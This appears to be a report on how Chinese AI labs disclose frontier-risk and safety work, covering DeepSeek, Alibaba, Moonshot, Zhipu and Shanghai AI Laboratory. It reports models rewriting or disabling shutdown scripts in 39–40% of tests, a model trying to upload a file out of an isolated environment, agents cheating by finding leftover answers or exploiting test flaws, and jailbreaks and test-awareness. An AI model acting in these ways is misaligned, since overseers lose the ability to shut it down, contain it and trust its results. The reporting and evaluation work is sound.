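The engineers were far more precise about performance than about misbehaviour. They report that one technique cut peak memory use by 40.2%, but they give no rate for attempts to cheat and do not say whether the released models still behave this way. They acknowledge that the access controls solve only part of the problem, and they left these controls out of their experiments. Readers can tell that DeepSeek has seen such behaviour and responded to it, but not how well the response worked.

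### The commissioned test of V4 Pro

DeepSeek went considerably further in November 2026, when it paid for an outside assessment of frontier risk. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The two sides agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the results. DeepSeek also agreed not to review, change or block the findings, according to Stan's *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (2026).

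Concordia AI compared the August version of V4 Pro with the April version and with models from Zhipu, Moonshot and OpenAI. It concluded that V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas. The model could help a user find and exploit software vulnerabilities but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It also beat human baselines on some biology tests. The model's safety had improved substantially since April.

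The results on loss of control were mixed. V4 Pro showed limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods. But it rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being shut down in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails (outside filters and checks added to a model), and in 12% with them. The 40% figure is the relevant one for people who run the downloaded weights themselves.

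Jailbreaks that adapted to the model's defences lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk. Stan notes that FAR.AI, an American research group, had earlier called V4 Pro's safeguards brittle.

In October, the Beijing group Fangcun AI found something similar when it tested a smaller DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash, without funding from the company. According to AsiaOne, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, but in only 2% when it was explicitly instructed to allow shutdown. The similarity between the 39% and the earlier 40% is probably a coincidence, since the models and tests were different. Both groups found that the models often seemed to recognise a test, so neither figure is a reliable guide to behaviour in ordinary use.

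The assessment is a limited disclosure. It appeared more than three months after the August version, too late to influence the release. Concordia AI tested the model through DeepSeek's API, so it could not show how DeepSeek handles unreleased models. The assessment also does not establish what DeepSeek would do about a 40% result, or what result would make the company withhold a model. DeepSeek did not answer the South China Morning Post's questions about the assessment.

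### Liu Shengyu's post

One DeepSeek employee, Liu Shengyu, has been much less reserved than the company. Liu works on AI infrastructure and entered Peking University as an undergraduate in 2021. On 13 September 2026, after the release of V4.1-Flash, Liu published a personal blog essay about living alongside AI with superhuman abilities, and it went viral.

*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates the main passages. Liu imagines two futures. In one, AI makes everyone richer and society approaches communism. In the other, which Liu names after the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, a few technology companies control most resources and only a tiny minority can use the best AI.

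Liu writes kernels, the small, fast programs that carry out a model's calculations on its chips, and expects AI to write them at least as well within six months to a year. Liu keeps working anyway, reasoning that other companies would build the same models if one engineer stopped: "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too." This race argument comes from inside a Chinese lab and is about competition with other companies more than with another country.

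The essay shows that at least one person at DeepSeek thinks seriously about superhuman AI, but Liu writes little in it about losing control of such AI. Liu worries about who will own the technology, and proposes making the most advanced AI cheap and open to everyone, partly out of deep distrust of Anthropic and OpenAI. That goal is Liu's reason for staying at DeepSeek.

If Liu's colleagues share this view, they may see open release as DeepSeek's contribution to a safe future and feel less need for a separate safety plan. This is speculative, since Liu is one engineer and does not speak for the company.

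The essay is also evidence of what people feel able to say. Liu breaks off the passage about communism to remark that the censors might not let it through, but expresses no such worry when discussing superhuman AI. As of 18 September the essay was still online, and Chinese media, including the state-owned outlet Yicai, had covered it sympathetically. According to Zhang, DeepSeek had neither endorsed it nor asked Liu to remove it. An employee could evidently write in very strong terms about AI surpassing people without immediate punishment. But a founder would attract more scrutiny, and Liu's hostility to American labs probably made the essay more welcome.

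### Why these subjects and not others?

DeepSeek is more open about some subjects than others, which a general preference for keeping quiet would not explain. It describes how to train a reasoning model but not where the data came from, and it published R1's failures on discrimination questions while reportedly keeping its frontier tests private.

Many of the facts DeepSeek withholds could cause it legal or political trouble. Details of its chips might help American officials who suspect it of evading export controls, and a list of data sources might help copyright holders. Poor results on a test for frontier risks might alarm the CAC. The American developers OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, keep the weights of their best models private but publish risk reports. Companies in both countries seem to decide what to release by whether it would help or hurt them, and their governments, investors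 and customers reward different disclosures.

This account fits the period up to the summer of 2026 better than what followed. The sandbox paper and the V4 Pro assessment both contain findings that a cautious lawyer would have preferred to leave out. Concordia AI's assessment also came after DeepSeek had accepted outside money, including a good deal from the state. If Sun's explanation were right, DeepSeek should by then have been more cautious about publicising risk. DeepSeek could reasonably have expected the August version to do better than its predecessor, but it gave up the power to suppress a bad result.

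A safety framework would be a different kind of statement, because it would commit DeepSeek in advance to thresholds for stopping. If Wang is right that Chinese founders leave such questions to the state, DeepSeek's habit of keeping a low profile explains the missing framework better than the missing test results. Even then, the explanation is only partial, because Zhipu promised at Seoul to set such thresholds and suffered no obvious penalty.

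The habit also cannot explain why disclosure increased when it did. Memories of Jack Ma's treatment were much the same in November 2026 as in June. Yet DeepSeek commissioned its assessment during an autumn when several Chinese companies took public steps on safety (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Thorbecke attributes the change to the debate abroad and growing pressure at home, including the planned AI law. DeepSeek's founder still gave few interviews, but the company had found a way to publish frontier-risk results without presenting them itself.

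## Alibaba's Qwen team and Moonshot

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, used to be almost as reserved as DeepSeek's founder. But in September 2025 he devoted a keynote to artificial superintelligence (ASI) and presented it as the goal of Alibaba's work. Alibaba has not said how people would keep such a system under control. Moonshot, a much smaller company, took a concrete step on one frontier risk in October 2026, about three weeks before Alibaba did something similar.

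### Eddie Wu's road to superintelligence

Wu spoke on 24 September 2025 at Alibaba's annual cloud conference in Hangzhou. According to the English transcript in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*, Wu described artificial general intelligence as apparently inevitable and as only a beginning. AI would go on to become ASI, which surpasses human cognition and can improve itself. Wu expected this to happen in three stages:

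- "Emergence of intelligence": models learn from the text that people have put online and approach the best human performance in many subjects.
- "Autonomous action": models use tools and write code to pursue goals that people set. Wu thought AI had reached this stage in 2025.
- "Self-iteration": models learn from raw data about the physical world and begin to upgrade themselves.

In the last stage, models would build their own training infrastructure, optimise their data pipelines and upgrade their own architectures. Wu called this a critical milestone and compared reaching it to pressing an accelerator. A year later, TC260 warned that such recursive self-improvement might exceed people's ability to predict and control it.

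Wu said general AI would free people from 80% of routine work, and superintelligence would produce "super scientists" who could tackle disease, clean energy and interstellar travel. Alibaba would spend 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) on AI infrastructure over three years, and Wu expected its data centres to use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022.

In the speech, Wu asked how people would coexist with an intelligence greater than their own. He began his answer with "We are optimistic about the future" and then described programmers who give an instruction and have a working system the next morning. He did not mention misuse, loss of control or safety testing. He mentioned privacy once, as a weakness of using models over the internet instead of running them on one's own devices.

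That November, Wu presented a version of the three stages again at the government-backed World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. zhangxinyue (2025) reported for the business outlet TMTPost that Wu again stressed the vast computing power this future would require. Alibaba sells computing power, and Wu had said in Hangzhou that only five or six "super AI cloud" platforms might eventually serve the whole world.

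Afra's essay *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled* called the Hangzhou speech the first serious promotion of superintelligence by a major Chinese technology company, and contrasted it with the caution after Ant Group's listing was halted in 2020. The editor of ChinaTalk, which republished the essay, thought that Wu seemed sincere but that the rise in Alibaba's share price probably explained more than his sincerity did.

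The speech fits poorly with the theory that Chinese executives simply avoid attention. Regulators had punished Alibaba a few years earlier, yet its chief executive still promised superintelligence. That promise appeals to investors and to officials who want growth, but an account of how superintelligence might go wrong appeals to neither. This is close to Sarah Sun's commercial explanation of the silence on safety.

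### The Qwen team's filter

The day before Wu's speech, the Qwen team released Qwen3Guard, which Qwen (2025) describes as the first safety guardrail model in its family. A guardrail model is a separate program that assigns a risk level and a category of harm to users' prompts and the main model's answers, so that the service's operator can block the worst of them. Qwen3Guard works in English, Chinese and other languages, and can check an answer while the main model is still writing it.

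This is useful and suits the Chinese pre-launch review. But a filter checks only text, so, like the review, it is weak on loss of control. People who download Qwen's weights can also run them without the filter.

Alibaba has published few safety test results alongside its filters. SemiAnalysis found safety results for 7 of Alibaba's 238 releases, counting every size and dated version separately. As far as outsiders could tell in the summer of 2026, Alibaba's safety work on its released models dealt mainly with harmful text.

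That changed somewhat on 16 November 2026, when Alibaba launched its flagship, Qwen4-Max. Stan (2026) reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* that the company had removed training data meant to improve the model's skill at cyberattacks. It kept the data for defensive tasks such as finding and fixing software flaws. It also added safety training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

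These measures address frontier risk directly, but neither deals with loss of control. The cyber measure's effect is hard to judge without a test of the finished model. Defenders and attackers both need to find flaws, and their work differs mainly when the attacker writes a program to exploit one. A model with good defensive training may therefore still do much of an attacker's work.

Stan connects the changes to scrutiny of earlier Qwen models. In October, the Canadian AI company Cohere said that the open-weight model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment.

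### Safety or business?

Alibaba also kept the weights of Qwen4-Max private but promised to release smaller versions soon, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). The Spanish news agency EFE (2026) described Qwen4-Max as a closed model with training data removed to limit cyberattacks. From this description, a reader could easily conclude that Alibaba closed the model to keep it from hackers.

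Alibaba's launch post announced the safety measures and the closed model together but did not present one as the reason for the other. PyTorchKR's Korean account, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), notes that the post does not mention releasing the flagship's weights. It describes the model as the first of its generation and says that smaller open models will follow.

Alibaba had commercial reasons to close its best models long before this launch. Its top models had been closed since late 2025, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Alibaba had also unveiled Qwen3-Max as a closed model on the same day that Wu said in his Hangzhou speech that Qwen had chosen openness and wanted to be the "Android" of the AI era.

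In April 2026, the Financial Times' *China’s Alibaba shifts towards revenue over open-source AI* described the dispute behind this policy. Zhou Jingren, a former chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud, took over the AI division after senior members of the Qwen team left, including Lin Junyang, a leading advocate of open models. A person familiar with Alibaba's strategy complained to the newspaper that open source "doesn't provide value for the cloud business".

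Other accounts from that spring also give commercial reasons for the closures. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* attributed those at Alibaba and Zhipu to the need to make money, since Chinese labs have far less capital than American ones. The Edge Singapore noted that closed models let Alibaba keep more control and charge more users directly. Digital Today reports that Alibaba Cloud cited relatively low popularity on Hugging Face as its reason for closing Qwen's Omni series.

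The best evidence for a safety motive is that Alibaba posted the weights of Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026, the first time it had done so for a Max model, but kept its next flagship closed three months later. Revenue alone does not obviously explain the change. In between, the Chinese government published its strongest warnings yet about AI and Cohere made its accusation, so Alibaba's managers may well have become more nervous.

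Still, the evidence better supports a business reason for withholding the weights. A company that withheld them for safety would have some interest in explaining what had worried it and why its smaller models were safe enough to release. Keeping the model closed reduces risk whatever the motive, because Alibaba can monitor how customers use it and change it when something goes wrong. But that protection lasts only as long as the commercial case for it, and Alibaba has not promised to keep later flagships closed.

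### Moonshot cuts its model's hacking skills

Moonshot took a similar precaution with its training data but made the opposite decision about the weights. On 24 October 2026, it said that it had reduced the cyber-offensive capabilities of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Reuters). It planned to publish the weights by 4 November. Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

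In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) describes Moonshot's launch post as mostly benchmark gains but singles out one section as unusual. In that section, Moonshot frankly explains how it measured the model's ability to write working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw, and how it deliberately reduced that ability.

This is quite close to what a developer would do under a frontier safety framework. Moonshot tested for a dangerous capability, decided that the model had too much of it for an open release, and reduced it before releasing the weights. Under a framework, Moonshot would also publish the level it considers too high and what it would do if a future model still exceeded that level after a similar reduction.

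The decision weakens the idea that Chinese labs say little because their models are too far behind to be dangerous. Kimi K3 had been well behind the top American models in the July government cyber test, yet Moonshot thought its successor's hacking skills were worth reducing. An outside tester had also seen Kimi K3 exploit a flaw in its test environment.

Cutting the hacking data does not seem to have ruined the model for programmers. Stan cites results from Alibaba's own charts for Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding agents on realistic tasks. Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 59.6 and Qwen4-Max at 48.5. It might have scored higher with the hacking data left in, though only Moonshot could know. Still, the result could somewhat reassure a company that feared losing customers over such a precaution.

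Removing data also has an advantage over teaching a model to refuse, because users of an open-weight model can train refusals away. If the model never learned the skill properly, they have to teach it the skill themselves, which takes data, computing power and expertise. A well-funded criminal group or a government could probably do it.

The protection has a more basic gap. According to Maier, K3.1 Pro uses the same base model as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. Moonshot had already posted K3's weights that summer, so anyone who wants a version from before the cut can still use K3.

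### A release that cannot be reversed

Alibaba can block certain requests, retrain Qwen4-Max or shut the service down if it discovers that the model helps people make weapons. If Moonshot discovers the same problem in a model whose weights are public, it can publish a safer version and ask people to switch, but it cannot delete the copies on other people's computers and will not know who has them.

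In the Hangzhou speech, Wu said that Qwen models had been downloaded more than 600 million times and that other developers had adapted them into 170,000 derivative models. Downloads had reached about 3 billion by August 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Downloads greatly overstate the number of users, since one developer may download the same files many times. But each derivative may inherit a flaw from the original, and Alibaba can't fix it remotely.

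Open release makes safety depend almost entirely on testing before launch. A safety framework for an open-weight developer would therefore need to be stricter than OpenAI's or Anthropic's in one respect. Those companies can count filters and account bans as safeguards, but an open-weight developer should assume that some users will remove every safeguard, and should assess what the model could do for them.

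One safety advantage of open weights is that outsiders can examine the model without the developer's permission and run it in an environment they control, as Cohere did with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Qwen4-Max is available only through Alibaba's services, so outside researchers depend on the access Alibaba chooses to give them. But outsiders usually test open weights after their release, when the results can no longer prevent it.

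### Could the companies afford to do more?

A lack of money, staff or computing power might explain why a lab publishes little about frontier risk. Alibaba and Moonshot make a good comparison because they differ so much in size. Alibaba has a cloud division, a research academy and the lawyers of a large listed company. Moonshot is a start-up founded in 2023.

A lack of resources does not seem to be the main obstacle to publishing. Alibaba has far more resources than Moonshot, but by the summer of 2026 neither had a frontier safety framework. That autumn both reduced their models' training in cyberattack, and Moonshot did so first. The big companies also have no lead over the start-ups in SemiAnalysis's count, though that count is flawed.

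Testing models for dangerous capabilities would also cost little for a company of Alibaba's size. The Astral Codex Ten blog essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that METR and Apollo Research, two American nonprofits that do this testing, have annual budgets of about $5 million and $15 million. It allows $25 million for a large company to do the same work, which is roughly 0.14% of Alibaba's planned average annual spending on AI infrastructure.

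The essay compares the cost of testing with the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-6, which it assumes to be $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing might add a thousandth to the total. For a Chinese start-up with a hypothetical training run of $250 million, the same $25 million would add 10%. The essay also cites people at AI labs who said that complexity and personnel would account for much of the burden, and a small company may not have specialists to spare. American chip restrictions increase the strain, because every test uses processors that could be training a model or serving customers.

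A shortage of resources may be part of the reason Moonshot does not test as widely as Anthropic. It does not explain Alibaba's testing well, or the lack of frameworks at both companies. Deciding in advance which test result would stop a release takes some expert time and very little computing power. Following that rule would be harder, because Moonshot might have to withhold weights it had promised by a certain date, and Alibaba might have to delay a model its cloud business was counting on.

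## Zhipu, the most outspoken of the four

Zhipu works under the same filing system and content rules as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, but its leaders discuss superintelligence more openly. It was the only one of the four to sign the Seoul commitments in 2024, and it has published at least one safety result every year since 2022. In October 2025 its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. Even so, Zhipu has never published a frontier safety framework.

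### Answers to an American questionnaire

Zhipu described its safety work in fairly detailed English answers to the surveys for the December 2025 and July 2026 editions of the institute's AI Safety Index.

When asked in 2025 whether it had a plan for keeping artificial general intelligence controllable, safe and beneficial, Zhipu chose "No, but we're working on it." In 2026 it told the Future of Life Institute that it had an internal plan but had not published it because the field was developing rapidly and much about the solutions was still uncertain.

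This is a weak reason for keeping the whole plan private. Google DeepMind published its unfinished work, and other researchers can criticise it. Zhipu may have a better, unstated reason. By July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a red line, and the index's reviewers criticised them for it. Zhipu avoids that criticism by publishing nothing it might have to retract.

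Zhipu's other answers also describe more safety work than outsiders can see:

- CAICT tested GLM-4.6 before release for "general safety issues" and could publish its findings afterwards without Zhipu's approval. No other company in the 2025 index allowed its testers this freedom.
- Between 20 and 30 technical staff worked in Zhipu's evaluation, safety and post-training teams. Zhipu preferred not to say what those teams did.
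- A written policy required Zhipu to notify a regulator if tests showed that a model exceeded the company's "unacceptable-risk" threshold.
- Zhipu could return its service to an earlier model within 12 hours, and had held a live emergency drill.

The staff figure is hard to interpret because Zhipu declined the survey's request to distinguish everyday product safety, such as blocking jailbreaks, from longer-term research. A post-training team may also spend most of its time making a model more useful. The institute counted no papers from Zhipu on extreme risks up to November 2025, compared with two from Alibaba and 34 from Anthropic.

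The notification policy implies that Zhipu has a threshold for withholding a model, but the public does not know what it is. In the 2025 survey, Zhipu said its safety framework was published, but the institute could find no such document. Zhipu may have misunderstood the question.

Returning to an earlier model does nothing about weights that people have already downloaded, so a test that Zhipu reported in 2026 is more relevant to an open-weight developer. Before releasing its flagship, Zhipu trained a version to be good at dangerous tasks, to learn what a determined user might achieve with the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic, which keep their flagships' weights private, said they had not done this for those models. But Zhipu reported testing this way only for deception and autonomy, not for biology, chemistry or cyberattack.

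Zhipu's grade for risk assessment fell from D+ to F between the two editions, though the index's experts still called the company more transparent than its Chinese peers.

### The delayed release of GLM-5.3

Zhipu was much more specific a month later. On 14 August 2026 it warned that its new model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that Zhipu would hold back the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Moonshot announced its own cyber precautions more than two months later.

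Zhipu's published test scores support the warning. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2, according to news.baeke.info (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. On a related test, ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours, while its predecessor completed 29. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, also gives a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, about twice GLM-5's.

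These figures are more useful than a general claim that the model is powerful. But as with GLM-5, Zhipu presents them as achievements, in a table with scores for other kinds of work. Zhipu said its models were improving fastest in the areas where they had been furthest behind the leading closed models, which readers could take as a warning or a boast.

Zhipu also worked with Chinese security teams to use the model for defence. After expert review, they had identified 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity. The oldest dated from 1981. Zhipu keeps a public ledger of these findings, which listed 53 as disclosed and 2,383 as under embargo. Such embargoes are normal because maintainers need time to fix a flaw before attackers learn of it. Outsiders can also check the ledger over time.

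But the release schedule may have undermined the embargo. Two weeks is very little time for maintainers to deal with more than 2,000 reports, some about decades-old code. If many of those flaws were still unfixed when Zhipu posted the weights, an attacker could have used the same model to look for them.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, contrasts Zhipu's temporary guardrails with the lasting restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic, which make organisations register to use their most capable hacking models. Zhipu's delay gave defenders a head start, after which anyone could download the model. Zhipu announced the two-week timetable before it had finished its safety tests, and did not name any result that would make it cancel the release.

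GLM-5.3's release was still one of the clearest safety disclosures any of the four companies made before the autumn. Zhipu told the public about a danger before releasing the weights, and accepted a short commercial delay because of it.

### Tang Jie's self-training model

Tang Jie, Zhipu's co-founder and chief scientist, is both concerned about safety and very ambitious. In July 2026 Tang told employees in an internal letter that the company would put research on artificial general intelligence ahead of short-term sales. The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan* quotes the letter: "Anything short of the summit is failure."

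Tang's letter set four technical priorities, according to TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026): long-running tasks, systems of autonomous agents, "fully self-training" models and "extreme safety governance". It singled out mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its decisions, as a major direction for safety research. Few Chinese executives have named a research method for this problem. But the letter was addressed to staff and became public through the Chinese outlet LatePost, so it is better evidence of what Tang thinks than of what Zhipu wants to tell the public.

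By September Zhipu had made some progress towards self-training. Tang wrote that a model had helped optimise the system that runs it, roughly tripling the system's throughput in two weeks, as reported in 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026). Tang described this as the smallest loop of recursive self-improvement and said the full version was still far away. People still set the goals, built the environments in which the agents worked, and reviewed every high-risk change.

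Engineers found that the agents often got stuck because they could not work out why a change had made things worse, and seldom because they could not write the code. A message that speed had fallen by 20% showed that something was wrong, but not where. Zhipu therefore gave the agents quick, specific measurements of whether a calculation was correct, where the time went and which option was faster. With this help, an agent cut the overhead of one data transfer from more than 30% to less than 1%.

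This method probably improves capability faster than safety. A computer can quickly and objectively measure a program's speed, but no comparable measurement shows whether a model would deceive the people overseeing it. If models improve fastest on whatever Zhipu can measure quickly, Tang's interpretability researchers will struggle to keep up.

Zhipu plans to take the loop much further. It recently raised 33.5 billion yuan and assigned 60% of it, about $3 billion, to recursive self-improvement. The next GLM model will train in environments the previous one helped build. Agents will collect tasks, attempt them, write programs that check the answers and decide whether each task is solvable. Models will also generate and review training data, and people will check samples.

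Human review of "high-risk" changes is a sensible safeguard for a small loop, but in a larger one people would have to pick out the risky changes from a very large number. If an agent wrote a checking program with a mistake in it, the next model could learn to exploit the mistake, and reviewers who looked only at samples might miss it. This is a practical concern because DeepSeek's agents had already searched for leftover answers to their tasks.

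Li (2026) reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that Tang called recursive self-improvement a critical route to general intelligence and warned that it would create new risks for human oversight. Tang was franker about the danger than Alibaba's Eddie Wu was when he described a similar future. But the remarks Li reports don't explain how Zhipu would notice that its oversight was failing, or when it would stop the self-improvement.

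This programme is also in some tension with Zhang Peng's signature on the superintelligence statement, because Zhipu is spending billions of dollars on a technique that could lead to the systems its chief executive wanted to prohibit. An executive can want a ban that binds everyone and continue working until there is one without flatly contradicting himself. Leading American executives take much the same position.

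### Why Zhipu says more

Zhipu's origin at Tsinghua University may partly explain why it is more outspoken than the other three labs. University researchers expect to publish and to meet foreign colleagues, and Zhipu has kept its academic ties. In January 2026 it co-hosted a summit on frontier AI with Tsinghua, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). The leaders of Moonshot and the Qwen team spoke there too, but contact with Tsinghua did not make their companies equally forthcoming. Zhipu's lack of papers on extreme risks suggests that its academic culture has affected what its leaders say more than what its laboratory publishes.

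Some of Zhipu's disclosures clearly came from its foreign engagement. Without the Future of Life Institute's survey, the public might not know that Zhipu has an internal plan. But this explanation is partly circular, because someone at Zhipu had to decide that the survey was worth answering, and DeepSeek and Alibaba could have answered it too.

The Hong Kong listing explains less of Zhipu's openness. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments, and Zhang signed the superintelligence statement, before the company went public around the start of 2026. Alibaba has been listed for much longer and says less. Hong Kong does require companies to disclose important risks in a prospectus, so even a founder who dislikes publicity has to say something. But these disclosures are meant to protect investors, so a dangerous model belongs in them mainly if it could lead to lawsuits, fines or lost sales. The requirement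 doesn't oblige a developer to publish a threshold for stopping. Zhipu has presented GLM-5.3's hacking scores to its shareholders as an achievement, noting that the model beat two leading American models on CyberGym.

The founders' views seem to matter most. Zhang signed a call for a ban, and Tang writes about self-improvement and its risks without waiting for a regulator to ask. In July 2026, as Beijing considered restricting foreign access to China's best open models, Tang argued publicly that AI security comes from openness and not from barriers (Popa, 2026, *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*). That position also served Zhipu's commercial interest, but a very cautious executive would have waited for officials to decide.

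### Which explanations survive

The contrast between Zhipu and the other three labs weakens the explanation that Chinese rules cause the silence. Zhipu must pass the same pre-launch review as its rivals and keep the same forbidden content out of its models' answers, yet it still warned about GLM-5.3 and answered a foreign survey. Fear of punishment also looks less convincing as an explanation, since Zhipu's leaders have discussed superintelligence for years without any obvious penalty.

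Companies under the same laws may receive different informal instructions. The Future of Life Institute cites a January 2025 Reuters report that Beijing had told DeepSeek not to engage with the media without approval. If the report is right, DeepSeek may be silent partly because of an order that Zhipu never received, and we could infer little about DeepSeek's freedom to speak from Zhipu's.

Language does badly as an explanation too, since Zhipu described its safety work in English.

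Distance from the frontier explains Zhipu's statements somewhat better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared the June model's overall ability to that of an American model released six months earlier, but its cyber ability to that of one released only four months earlier. In August, Zhipu published its most specific warning, which was about cyberattacks, an area in which it was catching up quickly. The smaller gap may help explain that warning, but it cannot explain the Seoul signature or Zhang's support for a ban, which both came well before GLM-5.3.

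The explanation that holds up best is that no one in China makes companies commit themselves publicly. Zhipu discloses test scores, a delay and the existence of a plan, but none of these limits what it can do with its next model. It promised at the Seoul summit to publish risk thresholds and says it already has one internally, but like DeepSeek, it has published none.

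## Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk management framework

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, during the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The framework is detailed, with thresholds for severe risks and instructions for developers whose models reach those thresholds. The leading Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu had published nothing comparable at the time.

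### A laboratory with little to sell

Concordia AI lists the laboratory as one of three state-backed labs that helped found the China AI Safety and Development Association, the network behind the revised industry commitments of 2025. In July 2025, Huo Fupeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, said that several institutions had set up the association "with the support of the government". According to Concordia AI, no official had publicly confirmed this before. The laboratory also organised a session on frontier AI at the conference with the local government of Shanghai's Xuhui district, which pays companies for getting their models through the filing system.

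The laboratory builds models, including SafeWork-R1, a reasoning model trained with an emphasis on safety, but it has no mass-market chatbot. Its researchers can therefore announce that a capability is dangerous without upsetting shareholders or delaying a launch that customers are waiting for, both of which Alibaba and Moonshot would have to consider.

### Capability and safety at 45 degrees

Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, presented the idea behind the framework at the 2024 conference and called it the "AI-45° Law". The name refers to a graph with a model's capability on the horizontal axis and its safety on the vertical axis. If the two rise at the same rate, they trace a line at 45 degrees. A developer whose models gain capability faster than safety falls below the line.

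*Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), a position paper by researchers at the laboratory and Tsinghua University, adds five levels of trustworthiness, covering perception, reasoning, decision-making, autonomy and collaboration. In July 2025 Zhou proposed a scale for general AI, from L1 to L5, with safety standards for each level. An L4 system would exceed 99% of human experts in many fields, and Zhou thought it would need "evolutionary reflective capabilities" to be safe.

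The "AI-45° Law" is a recommendation, since nothing forces safety to keep up with capability. It is also hard to apply literally, because safety has no agreed unit of measurement. A developer can show that a model's score on a coding test has doubled, but nobody can measure whether its safety has kept pace.

The idea is politically convenient, however, because it calls for safety work to catch up with capabilities without directly calling for a pause in capability development. Huo, whose commission is one of the main promoters of AI in the Chinese economy, praised it as a leading domestic example of frontier safety thinking. An official in that position would probably have found it harder to praise a promise to pause.

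### From a threat to a zone

Version 2.0 of the framework, released in July 2026, makes the principle more concrete by dividing risk management into six stages. A developer identifies risks, sets thresholds, analyses the model, evaluates how serious the risks are, reduces them, and assigns responsibility for the whole process. The risks fall into four categories: misuse, accidents, loss of control, and systemic risks, which arise from the way AI systems interact with each other and with society. Concordia AI and Zhipu kept the six stages when they later adapted the framework for open-weight models (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026).

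Developers analyse a risk by looking at three things together. The deployment environment is the setting in which people use the model, including any rules and oversight. The threat source is whoever or whatever could cause the harm, such as a criminal, a careless operator or the model itself. The enabling capability is the skill that makes the harm possible. A model that writes working exploits is less dangerous inside a security company that checks its staff than on a public website.

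The laboratory then draws two lines. A red line is an outcome that nobody should accept. A yellow line is an early warning, usually a concrete scenario that could lead to that outcome. A model's position relative to these lines puts it in one of three zones:

- **Green:** the developer can deploy the model routinely but should keep monitoring it.
- **Yellow:** the developer should strengthen the safeguards and control the model's deployment.
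- **Red:** the developer should suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk.

In a case of biological misuse, the outcome to prevent might be a deliberately started epidemic, the threat source a person with some laboratory training, and the deployment environment a public chatbot. Such a person could find much of the theory in textbooks but might get stuck when an experiment failed. Help with failed experiments would then be what Tse and colleagues call a bottleneck capability, one that largely determines whether the harm can happen.

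The laboratory tested whether models could find the mistakes in experimental protocols, what they knew about dangerous biology, how well they reasoned about it, and whether they refused inappropriate requests. In July 2025, it reported that it could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone, and that a firmer conclusion would require more detailed threat modelling.

A developer that reached that result about its own unreleased model would then have had to choose safeguards. Version 2.0 of the framework suggests checking users' identities, restricting the model's inputs and outputs, and overseeing where customers deploy it. But the laboratory had no authority over the models it had tested, and anyone could already download the DeepSeek and Qwen models.

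The laboratory also did not specify what a developer should do when it cannot tell which zone a model is in. Anthropic faced the same uncertainty about Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and released it with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon.

### The first evaluation

The biology result comes from *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a report by Shanghai AI Lab that accompanied the framework. The laboratory tested 18 models released before 10 July 2025. Eight were Chinese, two from DeepSeek and six from Alibaba. The others came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral.

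| Risk area | What the laboratory tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Breaking into servers to find a hidden item; writing exploits without help | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Biology and chemistry | Troubleshooting experiments; dangerous knowledge; refusals | Yellow zone possible for most models |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models in conversation | Most models in the yellow zone |
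| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure; deliberately doing badly in tests | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Secretly pursuing a different goal during AI development | No model crossed the yellow line |
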